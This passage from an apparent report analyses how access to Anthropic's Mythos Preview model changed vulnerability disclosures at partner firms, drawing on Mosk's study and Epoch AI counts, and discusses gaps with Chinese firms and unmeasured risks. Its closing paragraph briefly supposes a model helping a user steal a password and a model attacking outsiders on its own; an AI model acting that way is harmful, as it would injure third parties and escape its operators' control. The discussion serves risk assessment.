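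Published flaws are also an imperfect measure of discovery. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, or roughly 2,800 in six months, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported for about 50 partners in May. Many discoveries had evidently not become public. Firms also don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves, so part of the eightfold rise in such flaws could reflect firms disclosing more of what they find.

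Mosk can see when a vendor releases a fix but not when customers install it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and left 16% untouched. Those figures predate Mythos Preview, but they suggest that twice as many fixes may not make users twice as safe, because some customers may fall further behind in installing them.

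### Epoch AI's wider count

Epoch AI (2026) found a similar jump without using a comparison group. It tracks 21 makers of widely used software and hardware, including several open-source projects. These makers published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490.

This supports Mosk's finding that the extra flaws included many serious ones, but it can't show how much of the rise came from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI acknowledges that greater interest in looking for bugs may have contributed. Epoch AI's 21 organisations overlap only partly with Mosk's 13. They include Adobe and Samsung, for example, and Apache, a Glasswing participant that Mosk doesn't count among the firms with access. VulnCheck reports that Apache's CVEs rose by more than 170%, and that at least one outside researcher used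 Claude to find a flaw in Apache's software that attackers later exploited.

Oracle probably had a large effect on Epoch AI's total. In Mosk's data, Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 per month before the launch to about 719 per month between June and September, more than any of the 13 firms with access. Oracle may have had Mythos Preview by then, but it has not said how much of the work the model did.

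The rise soon spread far beyond these companies. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 4,417 CVEs from all sources in February and 17,223 in November. Combining its totals with Mosk's averages suggests the 13 firms account for only about a fifth of the increase from the six months before the launch to the six months after. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who believes AI search caused most of this year's rise. Much of that search must have used models other than Mythos Preview.

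### The gap between firms, and the dangers left unmeasured

Mosk concludes that firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to excluded firms. In practice this finding is about China, because although he also names Russia, the nine Russian firms in his sample had only ten flaws in total during the main study period.

The gap opened because the firms with access sped up, not because Chinese firms slowed down. Flaws published in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193. Outside researchers who had specialised in the partners' code also reported more flaws in Chinese products after the launch, although very few people were involved. That may have slightly offset the Chinese firms' disadvantage. Chinese companies also benefit when a partner fixes an open-source component that they use.

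Mosk couldn't test whether attackers had moved to Chinese products, because evidence of attacks on those products arrives a median of 175 days after the flaw becomes public. For the firms with access, it usually arrives by the day the flaw becomes public. He also leaves open how long the gap will last once similar models spread. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been available since November, so Chinese firms may already have much of what they lacked in April.

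The study measures the effects of giving the model to defenders, so it can't show how dangerous the model would be if attackers had it, including how many more attacks they could carry out and whether its safeguards would stop them. If attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, a steady number of exploited flaws suggests only that the extra disclosures didn't help them much.

Some dangers would never appear in this kind of data. An approved user might steal a password with the model's help and enter a competitor's network without exploiting a software flaw. A model that attacked outsiders on its own might not need a flaw either. The records also leave out flaws that partners have found but not yet published. A thief who copied a partner's list of these flaws could attack before customers had a fix to install.
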